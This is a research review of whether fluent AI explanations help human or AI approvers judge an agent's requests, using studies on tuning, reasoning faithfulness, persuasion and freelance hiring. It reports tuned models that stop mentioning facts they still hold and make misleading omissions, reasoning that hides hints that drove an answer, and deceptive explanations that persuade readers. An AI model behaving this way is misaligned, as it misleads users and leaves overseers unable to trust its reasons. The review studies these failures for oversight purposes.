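Here r is the correlation between the probability that a model gives to a statement in a multiple-choice question and whether it asserts the statement in its answer. The index is close to 0 if the model asserts just the statements to which it gives a high probability. It is also close to 0 if the model consistently asserts the opposite, because a systematic liar isn't indifferent to the truth. If its assertions are unrelated to its probabilities, the index is 1. An honest mistake leaves the index low, because the model also gives a high probability to the false statement it asserts.

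Liang and colleagues compared small Llama models before and after tuning for immediate user satisfaction. In a simulated shop, the assistant received information about products and helped a customer who wanted a particular feature. The information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or left this unclear. After tuning, the index was 0.285 higher (confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). The model's multiple-choice answers suggested that it had mainly stopped reporting the facts, rather than lost track of them. The table shows how one of the models, Llama-3-8b, described the feature.

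| Assistant's information | Training stage | Claimed the feature was present | Expressed uncertainty | Claimed it was absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | Before tuning | 87.5% | 8.8% | 3.7% |
| | After tuning | 97.8% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Nothing about the feature | Before tuning | 20.9% | 62.3% | 16.8% |
| | After tuning | 84.5% | 9.7% | 5.8% |
| Feature absent | Before tuning | 11.8% | 26.3% | 61.9% |
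| | After tuning | 67.9% | 6.3% | 25.8% |

Before tuning, the assistant expressed uncertainty about seven times as often when it had no information as when it had good news (62.3% against 8.8%). After tuning, the ratio was nearly ten (9.7% against 1.0%), so an expression of doubt was still a good warning, but it had become rare. Before tuning, a definite answer was only 0.41 times as likely when the information was missing as when the news was good, so a customer could take some reassurance from one. After tuning, that ratio was 0.91, and a definite answer gave almost no indication of whether the assistant had any basis for it.

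If an agent's requests followed this pattern, an approver should still take "I have not checked the phone app" seriously, but should not infer that the agent had checked just because it left such a sentence out.

The shop was an extreme case, because the tuning rewarded satisfaction before customers could discover what they had bought. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, the forms of misleading wording that the study tracked increased by only about 8 to 10%, compared with 27 to 58% in the shop. The models are also small and old by current standards. The experiment shows that training can suppress a model's expressions of doubt even when the model still has the information that justifies the doubt, but it doesn't show how much this happens in today's agents.

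### Reasons that leave out the cause

When a language model agent gives a reason for deleting 41,200 accounts, it generates the reason word by word, based on the preceding text, including the request and the list of accounts. It doesn't retrieve a record of the computation that produced the list, so it may write the reason people would usually give for such a deletion. Training could reward explanations that match the real cause, but a rater who reads only the explanation can't tell whether it does.

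Researchers can test whether a model's explanation reflects what influenced its answer by planting a cause and checking whether the explanation mentions it. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) added hints to mathematics problems and looked for them in the models' written reasoning. Hints that leaked the answer raised accuracy to as much as 87%, but the reasoning acknowledged them only 1–3% of the time. Accuracy reached 77% with hints that invited the model to agree with a suggested answer, and the reasoning acknowledged these hints 17–47% of the time.

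The reasoning acknowledged the hint much more often when it was an equation that led to the correct answer, at rates often above 80%. An equation may be easier to fit into a worked solution than a bare number, and the rate of acknowledgement may depend on what a normal solution looks like. In the deletion example, an old clean-up script that supplied the list would be more like a leaked answer, because a reason based on logins reads well without mentioning the script.

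Asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers doesn't reliably help. When Liang and colleagues did this with GPT-4o-mini, empty rhetoric became 20.9% more common and literally true but misleading statements became 11.5% more common.

### Signs of error that remain

Good and bad answers may still differ in some features of their wording, such as how hesitant it is. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) analysed which phrases in models' reasoning go with high or low confidence, and "perhaps" had one of the strongest associations with low confidence. Because the paper analysed confidence rather than correctness, it doesn't show how many errors a reader could detect from hesitant wording. A reader who relied on this cue would also miss confident mistakes, as listeners do when a speaker is sure of something false. An approver can see these phrases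 only if the software displays the model's reasoning and not just a tidy summary.

For the simulated shop, Liang and colleagues also estimated how other kinds of wording related to the value customers got from their decisions. Each estimate holds the other kinds constant, and a negative number in the table means that customers did worse when the answer contained that kind of wording.

| Wording | Before tuning | After tuning | Could a customer see it in one answer? |
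|---|---|---|---|
| Vague qualifiers such as "may help in some cases" | −0.15 | 0.04 | Yes |
| Claims without evidence | −0.58 | −0.53 | Often, by looking for the evidence |
| True statements that mislead by omission | −0.49 | −0.89 | Only by knowing what is missing |
| Empty rhetoric | 0.11 | 0.08 | Yes |

Vague qualifiers predicted worse decisions before the tuning but not after it, so a customer who had learned to distrust them could no longer rely on that sign. Unsupported claims were still a warning. Misleading omissions, which are the hardest to notice, became the most harmful. The request to delete the accounts has such an omission, because it doesn't mention the phone app.

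The estimates don't show how often each kind of wording appears in right and wrong answers, so they can't be converted into likelihood ratios. The labels came from another language model, which agreed with the majority of human raters 70–90% of the time, but the human raters agreed very little with one another. A customer reading a single answer might therefore miss even the visible signs.

Length and detail look less promising as signs of good reasoning. The studies of length measure what people and reward models prefer, and a model that has learned to write long answers may do so whether or not they are right. Detail can also mislead: in one of Wen and colleagues' examples, the tuned model invented statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing with the wrong answer. Specific figures give an approver definite claims to check, but without that check they are no guarantee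 that the answer is right.

Software that examines a model's internal activity might detect errors that leave no trace in the wording. Wen and colleagues tried one such method, which had been tested on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs. In that test, it ranked a flawed program as more suspicious than a sound one 99.3% of the time, but it did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own tuned model.

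Another approach is to ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree in meaning. A model with no firm basis for an answer may give a different one each time. A single answer can't show this, however polished or rough it is, so the approver or the software has to request more. Tuning limits how often the method can work. In work by Liu, cited in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, all the answers had the same meaning for 40–79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. If errors were spread evenly over the questions, a check for disagreement would miss at least that share of them.

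Having the agent justify the deletion request several times would reveal some problems more readily than others. An agent that misreads the login column would probably give the same reason ten times, because every attempt would start from the same misreading. If the list had actually come from an old script, the agent might cite missing logins in one attempt and duplicate records in the next. An approver who saw both would have reason to be suspicious, but the usual approval screen shows only one reason.

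## Experiments with readers of machine-written text and explanations

An approver who sees a single machine-written reason has to judge it on its own. Researchers have put people in roughly this position with science summaries, exam answers, news headlines and business proposals. Some experiments asked people how true a text or an answer seemed, and others asked them to accept or reject it. None of the experiments described here compared polished and rough versions of the same explanation, so it matters what each one changed instead.

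### True and fabricated summaries

*Beyond "Made with AI"* makes the most direct claim about polish. Its 81 participants each rated three short academic summaries, on silk, matcha and quantum computing, from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). The researchers built the fabricated summaries around inventions such as a "Hua Dynasty" in ancient China and a molecule called Theanine-B, and matched them to the true ones in length, tone and scholarly style. Each participant read one summary on its own, one with a "Made with AI" banner, and one with a panel showing how many of its claims had evidence behind them.

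| What accompanied the text | Fabricated summaries | True summaries | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.28 (silk, matcha) | 5.78 (quantum computing) | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 5.04 (quantum computing) | 6.70 (silk, matcha) | 1.66 |
| Evidence panel | 3.93 (matcha) | 8.08 (silk, quantum computing) | 4.15 |

When nothing accompanied the text, the fabrications scored slightly higher than the true summaries, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.43). The researchers call this the "Fluency Trap" and suggest that participants used good writing as a substitute for truth. Some participants described doing this, including one who went by "how the text was worded and flowed". However, people are often wrong about why they judged something as they did, as the choice-blindness experiments showed.

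The experiment can't show that fluency was responsible, because all the summaries were fluent. The researchers also excluded experts on the topics. A reader who doesn't know the early Chinese dynasties can't tell that one of them is invented, and might have had the same trouble with a badly spelt version. Testing the effect of polish would have required writing some of the fabrications in rougher prose, to see whether those received lower ratings.

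Another problem is that, with no signal, the true summary was always about quantum computing and the fabricated one was always about silk or matcha. Each person saw each display only once, so nobody rated both a true and a fabricated summary without a signal. If quantum computing sounds less believable than silk or matcha, that alone could have hidden any ability to spot the fabrications.

The results with the banner suggest that this may have happened. The same banner appeared on true and fabricated summaries, so it couldn't help participants tell them apart, yet the true ones scored 1.66 points higher. In that condition, the topics of the true and fabricated summaries were swapped. If topic, truth and the banner each shift a rating by a fixed amount, the four averages in the first two rows imply that being about quantum computing lowered a summary's rating by about 1.1 points, the banner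 lowered it by about 0.2, and being true raised it by about 0.6. The last figure has a margin of error of roughly 0.8, so participants may have had a slight ability to tell true summaries from fabricated ones, or none at all.

Even without this problem, failing to find a difference would not prove that there was none. A rough confidence interval calculated from the p-value runs from 1.7 points in favour of the fabrications to 0.7 points in favour of the true summaries. Participants were clearly not good at this task, but the comparison can establish little more than that.

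The evidence panel produced a much larger gap, 4.15 points. The panel was designed to always be right, showing strong support for every true summary and none for the fabricated one. The experiment therefore shows that people will follow an accurate signal, and the researchers treat the result as an upper bound on such a panel's effect.

They also built an automatic version and tested it on 200 answers from GPT-4o-mini, 41 of which were wrong. Its full score ranked a wrong answer below a right one only 53.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An approver who trusted this version as much as participants trusted the perfect one would be relying on a score that is barely better than chance.

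### Length and expressions of doubt

Model explanations also differ in length and in how confident they sound. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied these two features separately. They used multiple-choice questions answered by GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and trivia questions answered by GPT-4o. They calculated the model's confidence in each answer from the probabilities it gave to the possible outputs. They then had the model explain its answer and asked people to estimate, from the explanation alone, how likely the answer was to be right.

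In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and tended to overestimate how often the models were right. This result partly depends on the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50–63% of the time. A reader who knew roughly how well these models usually perform would also have overestimated them here.

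The second experiment, with 179 people, used nine kinds of explanation, combining three lengths with three levels of stated confidence. Longer explanations made readers more confident that the answer was right. The model had chosen its answer before it wrote the explanation, so the extra length could not have improved the answer. Longer explanations may contain more reasons, and readers may have responded to those rather than to the number of words, but in this experiment neither indicated which answers were right.

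Steyvers and colleagues then tested explanations whose opening words matched the model's confidence, so that an explanation began with an expression of doubt when the model's confidence was low. This narrowed what they call the calibration gap, the difference between readers' confidence and the model's. It also narrowed the discrimination gap, the difference between how well readers and the model distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In terms of the hundred proposals, the opening words gave readers a cue with a likelihood ratio different from 1, even though every explanation was still in smooth prose.

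The method can only convey doubts that show up in the model's probabilities. Matching wording to confidence might help in the simulated shop, where tuning had suppressed expressions of doubt although the model still had the information behind them. But an agent that misreads the login column would probably give "inactive" a high probability, so its request to delete 41,200 accounts would open with a statement of confidence.

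### One-sided and two-sided explanations

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, participants had to accept or reject each answer rather than estimate how likely it was to be right. The problems came from the entrance exam for India's institutes of technology. Participants had finished high school but mostly could not solve such problems. Each saw eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. The five groups, of 25 people each, differed in what was shown with the answers.

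| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| The model's full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

The paper concludes that traces and arguments for the answer are "persuasive but not informative" and that only two-sided arguments, which argue both for and against the answer, improve discernment. Its figures only partly support this conclusion, which underrates traces. An argument for the answer raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong ones by only 4. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones, so discernment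 was as good with the trace as with two-sided arguments. Two-sided arguments reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most.

The differences may also be due to chance. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements. Even if we treat these as independent, the margin of error on a difference in discernment between two groups is about 19 points, which is larger than any difference in the last column.

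Two-sided arguments give the reader different information as well as sounding less one-sided. They help most if the case against contains a real objection. In the paper's example, the model's answer was right, and the case against consisted of mistakes someone could have made with the integral, such as forgetting a factor of one half. The equivalent for the deletion request would be "the login data may be incomplete". That might prompt an approver to ask about the phone app, but a model could attach the same sentence to every request it writes.

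The arguments for the answer were confabulated by design, since a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote them after DeepSeek R1 had answered. Yet in 83.0% of cases, participants said these arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for R1's own reasoning trace. A trace may not faithfully describe the model's computation either, but there is even less reason to expect another model's argument to do so.

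### From a rambling trace to a tidy summary

The comparison between the traces and their summaries is the closest this experiment comes to testing polish. The traces are rambling and repetitive, with interruptions such as "But wait". GPT-4o-mini condensed each one to fewer than 250 words. If traces are more confused when the answer is wrong, readers might notice the confusion in a trace but miss it in the summary.

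After each judgement, participants reported whether the reasoning had helped them. We can work out from the paper's figures how often the answer was wrong when they said it had helped and when they said it hadn't.

| | Answers wrong when the reader found the text helpful | Answers wrong when the reader found it unhelpful | Likelihood ratio of "unhelpful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 45% | 56% | 1.3 |
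| Summary | 48% | 53% | 1.1 |

An unhelpful trace was thus a weak warning, though stronger than an unhelpful summary. We would expect this if tidying up the text removed a useful cue. However, each row comes from about 200 judgements, so the difference between the ratios may well be due to chance. Even if the difference is real, better wording may not be the cause, because summarising also removes content and shortens the text.

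Participants' decisions differed much more than the warning justified. They accepted 87% of the answers whose trace they had found helpful and only 36% of the others. People rated helpfulness last, so they may have called some traces unhelpful because they had already rejected the answers, which could explain part of the gap. But if they formed their view of the trace before deciding, a modest difference in how well they followed the reasoning had a very large effect on what they accepted.

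### The "Persuasion Paradox" studies

Cohen, Feng and Bloch used the term "Persuasion Paradox" for the idea that fluent explanations increase people's confidence and their reliance on AI without reliably making them more accurate. They based it on three experiments with science and engineering students, who earned money for each correct answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the paper, describes the experiments more cautiously.

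In the first experiment, 27 students chose the missing panel in visual pattern puzzles. They answered once without help, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer, then stayed about the same (48.8%) after the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed when they saw the answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

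This is the pattern the name describes, but fluent prose may have little to do with it. The averages combine written explanations by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with heat maps, which contain no prose. Another program made the heat maps by colouring the parts of the image that had most influenced its answer. The study also had no group that answered a third time without an explanation, so some of the rise in confidence could come from looking again.

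The second experiment gave 100 students ten harder puzzles each, with AI answers that were right 60% of the time. Some saw only the answer, while others also got a written explanation, a heat map or the probability that the AI assigned to each option. When the AI was wrong, students with written explanations found the right answer 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for students who saw probabilities. The original abstract said that explanations substantially suppressed people's ability to recover from the AI's errors. The revised version reports that the differences among the groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.055). With 20 students per group, a real effect of that size could fail to reach significance. But the groups saw different puzzles and answers from different AI systems, so even a clear difference would have been hard to attribute to the explanations.

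In the third experiment, the explanations helped a lot. Eighty students answered questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, in which test-takers analyse short arguments. ChatGPT-5 supplied answers, and again 60% of them were right.

| Help | Followed the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
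| With the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With the AI's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Only the students given the AI's explanations did better than the AI alone. The explanations were fluent, and students rated them the clearest of the three kinds of extra help, so fluent text doesn't have to mislead.

One likely reason is that students had everything they needed to check the explanations on the page. Someone who reads that option B assumes its conclusion can reread option B. The explanations for the visual puzzles described shapes in words, which are harder to compare with a picture. The prompts also differed, because the researchers asked Claude to explain its best choice for each puzzle but asked ChatGPT-5 to comment briefly on every LSAT option. A student could therefore find something about the right option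 even when the AI had picked another one, much like the arguments for and against in the exam experiment. ChatGPT-5 was also a newer model than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Cohen and colleagues say they can't separate these causes.

Of these two tasks, approving the deletion looks more like the LSAT at first because the approver reads an argument in words, but that argument doesn't include the decisive fact, which is that the login column leaves out the phone app. A comment on every option would help an approver only if one of the options was "some of these customers use the app".

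### Making the wording more persuasive

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, come closer to isolating the effect of wording. They gave 320 people descriptions of real people and asked them to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and all but one group also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The researchers used only cases where the model made the same prediction in all three styles, and the explanations were similar in average length and reading level.

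Style made no detectable difference to accuracy (p = 0.44). People followed the AI significantly more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none, and probably also when it gave a persuasive one. The extremely persuasive style did not increase reliance further, and reliance seemed to decline. The neutral explanation therefore raised reliance at least as much as the persuasive ones. People also took longer to decide when they read the extremely persuasive explanation, perhaps because exaggerated language made them suspicious.

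The extra reliance did not make people more accurate, because much of it was on wrong predictions. People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Explanations increased how often people followed wrong predictions by about as much as they did for right ones, and in some conditions by more. This suggests that the two harms, higher acceptance and some loss of discernment, can occur together, although Marusich and colleagues had not planned this analysis and call it exploratory. The pattern appeared even though participants learned after every decision whether they had been right.

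Still, the experiment varied persuasiveness rather than polish. GPT-4o wrote all the explanations, so even the neutral ones were presumably grammatical and orderly. Changing the prompt can also change the reasons given, not just the wording.

Text can persuade without being easy to read. *When Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compared messages from models with messages from people who had an incentive to persuade. The models were more persuasive even though their messages contained harder words and more elaborate explanations, so simple vocabulary is unlikely to explain their success. Over successive questions, readers complied less with deceptive models but just as much with truthful ones. They had apparently learned from experience, even though the models presumably wrote just as well at the end as at the beginning.

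### When another AI reads the explanation

Some companies let a second AI system decide on an agent's requests. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence about this case. All 2,730 of its judgements came from two AI models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, rather than people. The models judged forecasts of one French household's weekly electricity use, sometimes with an explanation that one of them had written.

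In one of the five experiments, the models had to classify the size of a forecast's error into one of four categories. They were right 41.7% of the time when they saw the forecast and the figures behind it, and 39.2% of the time when they also saw an explanation of those figures. This difference could easily be due to chance. Across all five tasks, explanations did not improve accuracy, although this type of explanation had scored highly for coherence and plausibility in earlier tests.

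Confidence did tend to be higher with explanations. A control experiment used text that looked like an explanation but had no useful content, and its results suggested that the mere presence of text raised confidence. In the error-size task, however, most of the rise came from the added figures, and the further increase with an explanation was not significant. The most worrying result is that, with an explanation, the judges were less likely to flag unusual inputs on which the forecast was unreliable, probably because the explanation made the strange figures seem reasonable. A second AI reviewer could therefore be vulnerable to the same smooth justification as a human approver, but these experiments did not test how people would react.

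### Screening real proposals

Most of these experiments used tasks with a known answer and little at stake. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied a real task, screening entries to a 2024 global health competition for MIT Solve, a platform that funds social enterprises. Seventy-two experts and 156 volunteers decided which of 48 proposals should advance to the next round. They worked without AI, with only a pass or fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with a recommendation and a written rationale.

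Screeners rejected proposals 9 percentage points more often with AI help than without it. Including a rationale made no difference when GPT-4 rejected a proposal on objective grounds, such as failing a factual requirement. When the grounds were subjective, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale. Experts were affected as much as other screeners. A plausible explanation is that screeners could check an objective claim themselves but had little basis for disputing a well-expressed opinion.

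Following the AI more often could be reasonable if its recommendations are good. A later version, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues' *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), draws on 3,002 decisions and warns that rationales may lead people to reject promising but unconventional ideas. Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026) reports the newest results. Recommendations alone improved decisions, but recommendations with rationales did not, even though people followed them more. Screeners were particularly likely to accept an unwarranted rejection, and so turned down more proposals that an independent expert panel would have passed. The panel's opinion is only a proxy for the right answer, since nobody yet knows which proposals would have succeeded.

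The researchers attribute this to people reading the rationale instead of checking the proposal. Their data on mouse movements fit this explanation loosely. When a recommendation was to fail a proposal on objective grounds, screeners who clicked on it more were more likely to overrule it, especially if it came with a rationale. Rationales might therefore help the few who examine them closely but make everyone else less likely to look further.

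*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked participants' eye movements as they judged a shift plan. Participants with explanations spent more time looking at them and less looking at the plan. But they accepted no more of the AI's advice than participants without explanations, and felt no more confident. Reading an explanation can thus replace checking without changing the decision, at least in some tasks.

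None of this shows that polish was the cause. A rationale adds reasons, length and often confidence to a bare recommendation, and a clumsily written one might have had the same effect. If the deletion request had said only "delete 41,200 accounts", an approver might well have asked why, and then found out about the phone app. Any reason at all could have stopped the approver from asking.

### Deceptive explanations and faulty logic

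An approver can still check whether an explanation supports its conclusion. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), by Danry and colleagues, tested whether people do this when an AI system misleads them about the news. The 1,192 participants rated how much they believed headlines that an AI system had labelled true or false. Sometimes the system gave the wrong label and an explanation for it. These deceptive explanations were more convincing than honest ones.

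Danry and colleagues also distinguished logically valid explanations, whose truth would guarantee that the label was right, from invalid ones. When the system labelled a false headline as true, people believed the headline less if the explanation was invalid (regression coefficient −0.35, p = 0.02). This effect is described as an increase at one point in the preprint, but the minus sign and the preprint's interpretation show a decrease. Readers thus seem to have resisted some deceptive explanations because the reasoning was bad.

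The result for true headlines makes this less certain. The deceptive system claimed that these headlines were false, so readers who noticed the bad logic should have believed the headlines more. The coefficient was again negative (−0.31), though not significant (p = 0.13). If anything, readers given invalid explanations believed the headline less, whether the system called it true or false. Perhaps readers found these explanations unsatisfying and became more sceptical of everything on the screen. Valid and invalid explanations may also have differed in ways other than their logic.

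Even a reader who is good at logic could approve the deletion request. If "logins" covers every way of using an account, the argument is valid, and only someone who knows how the company records logins can see that the premise is false.

### What each comparison isolates

The table shows how close each study comes to changing the wording alone.

| Study | What differed | Same content? | Same length? | Same stated confidence? |
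|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond "Made with AI"* | Truth of the text, and the signal beside it | No | Roughly | Similar tone |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Length and stated confidence, separately | Same answer, but reasons could differ | Yes, when confidence varied | Yes, when length varied |
| *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* | Type of explanation | No | No | No |
| Cohen and colleagues | Type of help | No | No | No |
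| Marusich and colleagues | Persuasive style | Same prediction, but reasons could differ | Roughly | Probably not |
| Lukassen and colleagues (AI judges) | Explanation or none, with one control using empty text | No | No | No |
| Lane and colleagues | Rationale or none | No | No | No |
| *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* | Honesty and logical validity | No | Unclear | Unclear |

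## Hiring and scientific publishing after polished writing became cheap

Employers and journal editors read far more texts than participants in an experiment do, have something to lose if they judge badly, and can change their habits when those stop working. Records from before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 show what happened to written cues when almost anyone could produce good prose in seconds.

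Readers can keep relying on a cue after it stops working, or drop one that still works. Ideally, a study would measure both how well the writing predicted quality and how much weight readers gave it, but only one of the studies below does.

### Tailored proposals on Freelancer.com

On Freelancer.com, employers post small jobs, and workers reply with a price and a short written proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024. The jobs attracted 2.7 million applications.

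Galdin and Silbert had a language model grade proposals on nine criteria. Five assessed tailoring to the job, such as whether the worker had clearly read the post and understood its goal. The other four were more generic and covered relevant skills, relevant experience, clear and mostly grammatical English, and a professional tone. Tailoring counted double in the overall score, which ran from 0 to 18. A proposal got no points for tailoring if the worker had copied it almost word for word from another one.

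They expressed the value of a higher score as the price cut that would have improved a worker's chances of getting the job by the same amount. The last two rows of the table are calculated from their estimates. "SD" stands for standard deviation.

| | Before ChatGPT | After March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Value to employers of an overall score 1 SD higher | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Value of 1 SD on the tailoring criteria alone | $26.92 | $15.93 |
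| Value of 1 SD on the generic criteria alone | $6.58 | $3.85 |
| Rise in the chance of completing the job with a five-star rating, per SD of overall score | 4.7 points | 1.2 points |
| Rise in overall score when the same worker spent twice as long | 0.43 | 0.35 without the platform's AI tool, −0.24 with it |

Before ChatGPT, a proposal score one standard deviation higher helped a worker get hired about as much as lowering the bid by $26. Workers with higher-scoring proposals were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Galdin and Silbert argue that proposals worked as a signal because writing a good one took effort. Workers typically spent under a minute and a half reading the post and replying. Those who spent longer wrote more tailored proposals and did better on the job, and controlling for time spent weakened the link between score and success by about 41%.

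Polish seems to have mattered much less than tailoring. The generic criteria, which include grammar, tone, and mentions of skills and experience, were worth only about a quarter as much. Galdin and Silbert describe this value as statistically indistinguishable from zero, but their estimate is seven times its standard error, so the value was probably small but not zero. It may also partly reflect tailoring, which the estimate did not hold constant. Employers mostly wanted evidence that an applicant had read their post, and clean prose provided little of that.

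After language models spread, the link between tailoring an application and success fell from 4.7 points to 1.2, with a margin of error from −1.2 to 3.5, which excludes the old figure. Time spent on the application still predicted success nearly as well as before, but employers can't see how long a worker took, though they could once partly infer it from the text.

Galdin and Silbert somewhat overstate the change when they say that this signalling mechanism appears to have collapsed. Employers still valued a higher score at $14.85. The link between time and score turned negative only for proposals written with the platform's own AI tool. Among the other proposals, it was only slightly weaker than before, although some of those workers may have used ChatGPT.

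The average score of the proposals rose from 5.2 to 7.5, and the standard deviation rose from 3.0 to 4.6, so employers saw larger differences between proposals than before. But those differences had become less informative, as can happen in the model by Cowgill and colleagues.

Other changes may explain part of the decline. The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63, so employers may have read each one less carefully. Language models can also help a weak programmer finish a job, which would make any sign of ability a poorer predictor of success. The completion data also cover only hired workers, and a worker hired despite a poor proposal probably had some other advantage.

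### A simulated market without proposals

The study's best-known figures come from a simulation. Galdin and Silbert fitted a model of the market to data from before ChatGPT, then removed the proposals so that employers could choose only by price and by facts such as a worker's reputation and country. Without the proposals, employers in the model hire workers from the most able fifth 19% less often and workers from the least able fifth 14% more often.

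Nobody has observed these changes in hiring. The model's estimates of workers' ability are based on how much effort they put into their proposals, assuming that more able workers find this effort easier. In the model, employers give written proposals no weight, but real employers in 2024 still gave them some. The actual job completion rate after ChatGPT's release was 99% of its earlier level.

The simulated harm falls mainly on able workers, who tend to need higher pay and so lose out when employers can compare little except prices. Employers end up slightly better off, because wages fall by about 5%, which more than makes up for hiring weaker workers. Someone who approves an AI agent's actions gets no such compensation, because mistakenly deleting paying customers' accounts does just as much damage when the request was harder to judge.

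### Employers who stopped relying on tailoring

In April 2023, Freelancer.com introduced its own AI tool, which let workers on eligible membership plans generate a letter tailored to a job post with one click. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) examines how employers reacted, using 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs from January to September 2023. Employers could not see who had access to the tool or who had used it.

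The researchers measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the job post. The measure gives common words little weight and ignores word order and style, so it hardly measures polish. Workers who used the tool because they had gained access to it wrote letters that scored 1.31 standard deviations higher. Access most helped workers who had previously written generic letters, which narrowed the differences between workers.

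After the tool arrived, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from the employer to an applicant) fell by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. The next table, calculated from the estimates by Cui and colleagues, shows how many percentage points a letter one standard deviation more tailored added to a worker's chance of a callback. The average chance was about 7%.

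| | Before the tool | After the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Letters written without the tool | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| Letters written with the tool | – | 0.15 |
| Experienced employers | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Other employers | 0.48 | 0.34 |

The last two rows compare employers who had hired someone for similar work in the three months before the tool arrived with those who had not. The link fell by 51% among experienced employers and by 28.5% among the others. Cui and colleagues suggest that experienced employers noticed sooner that the letters had changed. But experienced employers had also relied more on tailoring to begin with, so their reliance had further to fall, and the two groups ended up relying on it almost equally.

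The change came within the first month. Most employers on the platform hire for a single project, so few could have learned from disappointing hires who had written well-tailored letters. They may have read about ChatGPT, or noticed that unusually many applicants seemed to have studied their post. This is more encouraging than the laboratory studies in which people needed feedback after each judgement to stop treating ease as a sign of truth. Readers can apparently drop a cue without such feedback, at least if they have dozens of letters to compare.

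A less flattering explanation is that employers may have seen only repetition of the job post in these letters. One letter written with the tool opened by restating the employer's request in nearly the same words, then claimed that the writer could do the job perfectly. It scored 0.54 on a measure that counts such repetition as tailoring, while the average before the tool was around 0.11. An employer could have been unimpressed by such a letter without knowing anything about AI or revising any belief about tailored letters.

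The fall of 36% among letters written without the tool is better evidence that employers changed their habits, because it suggests that they trusted well-matched letters less in general. But OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the tool arrived, and some workers probably used it for their letters, so this group probably also included machine-written letters that the platform's records did not mark as such.

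Before the tool arrived, callbacks rose steadily with tailoring. Afterwards, the advantage over the least tailored letters was smaller at every level. From this, Cui and colleagues ruled out one explanation for the weaker link between tailoring and callbacks: that employers cared only whether a letter met some minimum level of tailoring, and more letters now met the same standard.

As employers gave less weight to the letters, they turned to workers' histories. The link between callbacks and the platform's reputation score, which summarises past jobs and reviews, grew by 22%. The link between reputation and final offers did not reliably change. Wages and the proportions of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project also stayed about the same. Work histories may have made up for what employers no longer learned from letters, but tailoring had always had a small effect on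 who got a callback, so its loss may have been too minor to show up in such broad measures. A shift towards reputation also disadvantages newcomers, who have no history to show.

One result suggests that human effort could still make a difference. Workers sent more than three quarters of the tool's drafts within a minute of generating them. When the same worker spent about three minutes longer than usual on a draft, the chance of a job offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 0.44% for letters written with the tool. The editing itself may not have helped, because workers may have spent longer on the jobs that suited them best. Galdin and Silbert found that proposals written with the tool scored slightly lower on tailoring when the worker had spent longer on them. If both results hold, employers may have been responding to something in the edited letters that neither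 study's measure of tailoring captures.

### Readers who know that AI helped

In the experiments by Cowgill and colleagues, readers knew who had used AI, whereas employers on the platform had to guess. Each of 343 people wrote four short pitches in 2023, two in a field where they had experience and two in a field where they did not. Some applied for jobs in data science and management consulting, and others pitched start-ups in retail and education. They wrote each pitch unaided and could then rewrite it with ChatGPT. Another 801 people with relevant hiring or investing experience each read eight pitches and estimated how likely the writer was to have experience in the field.

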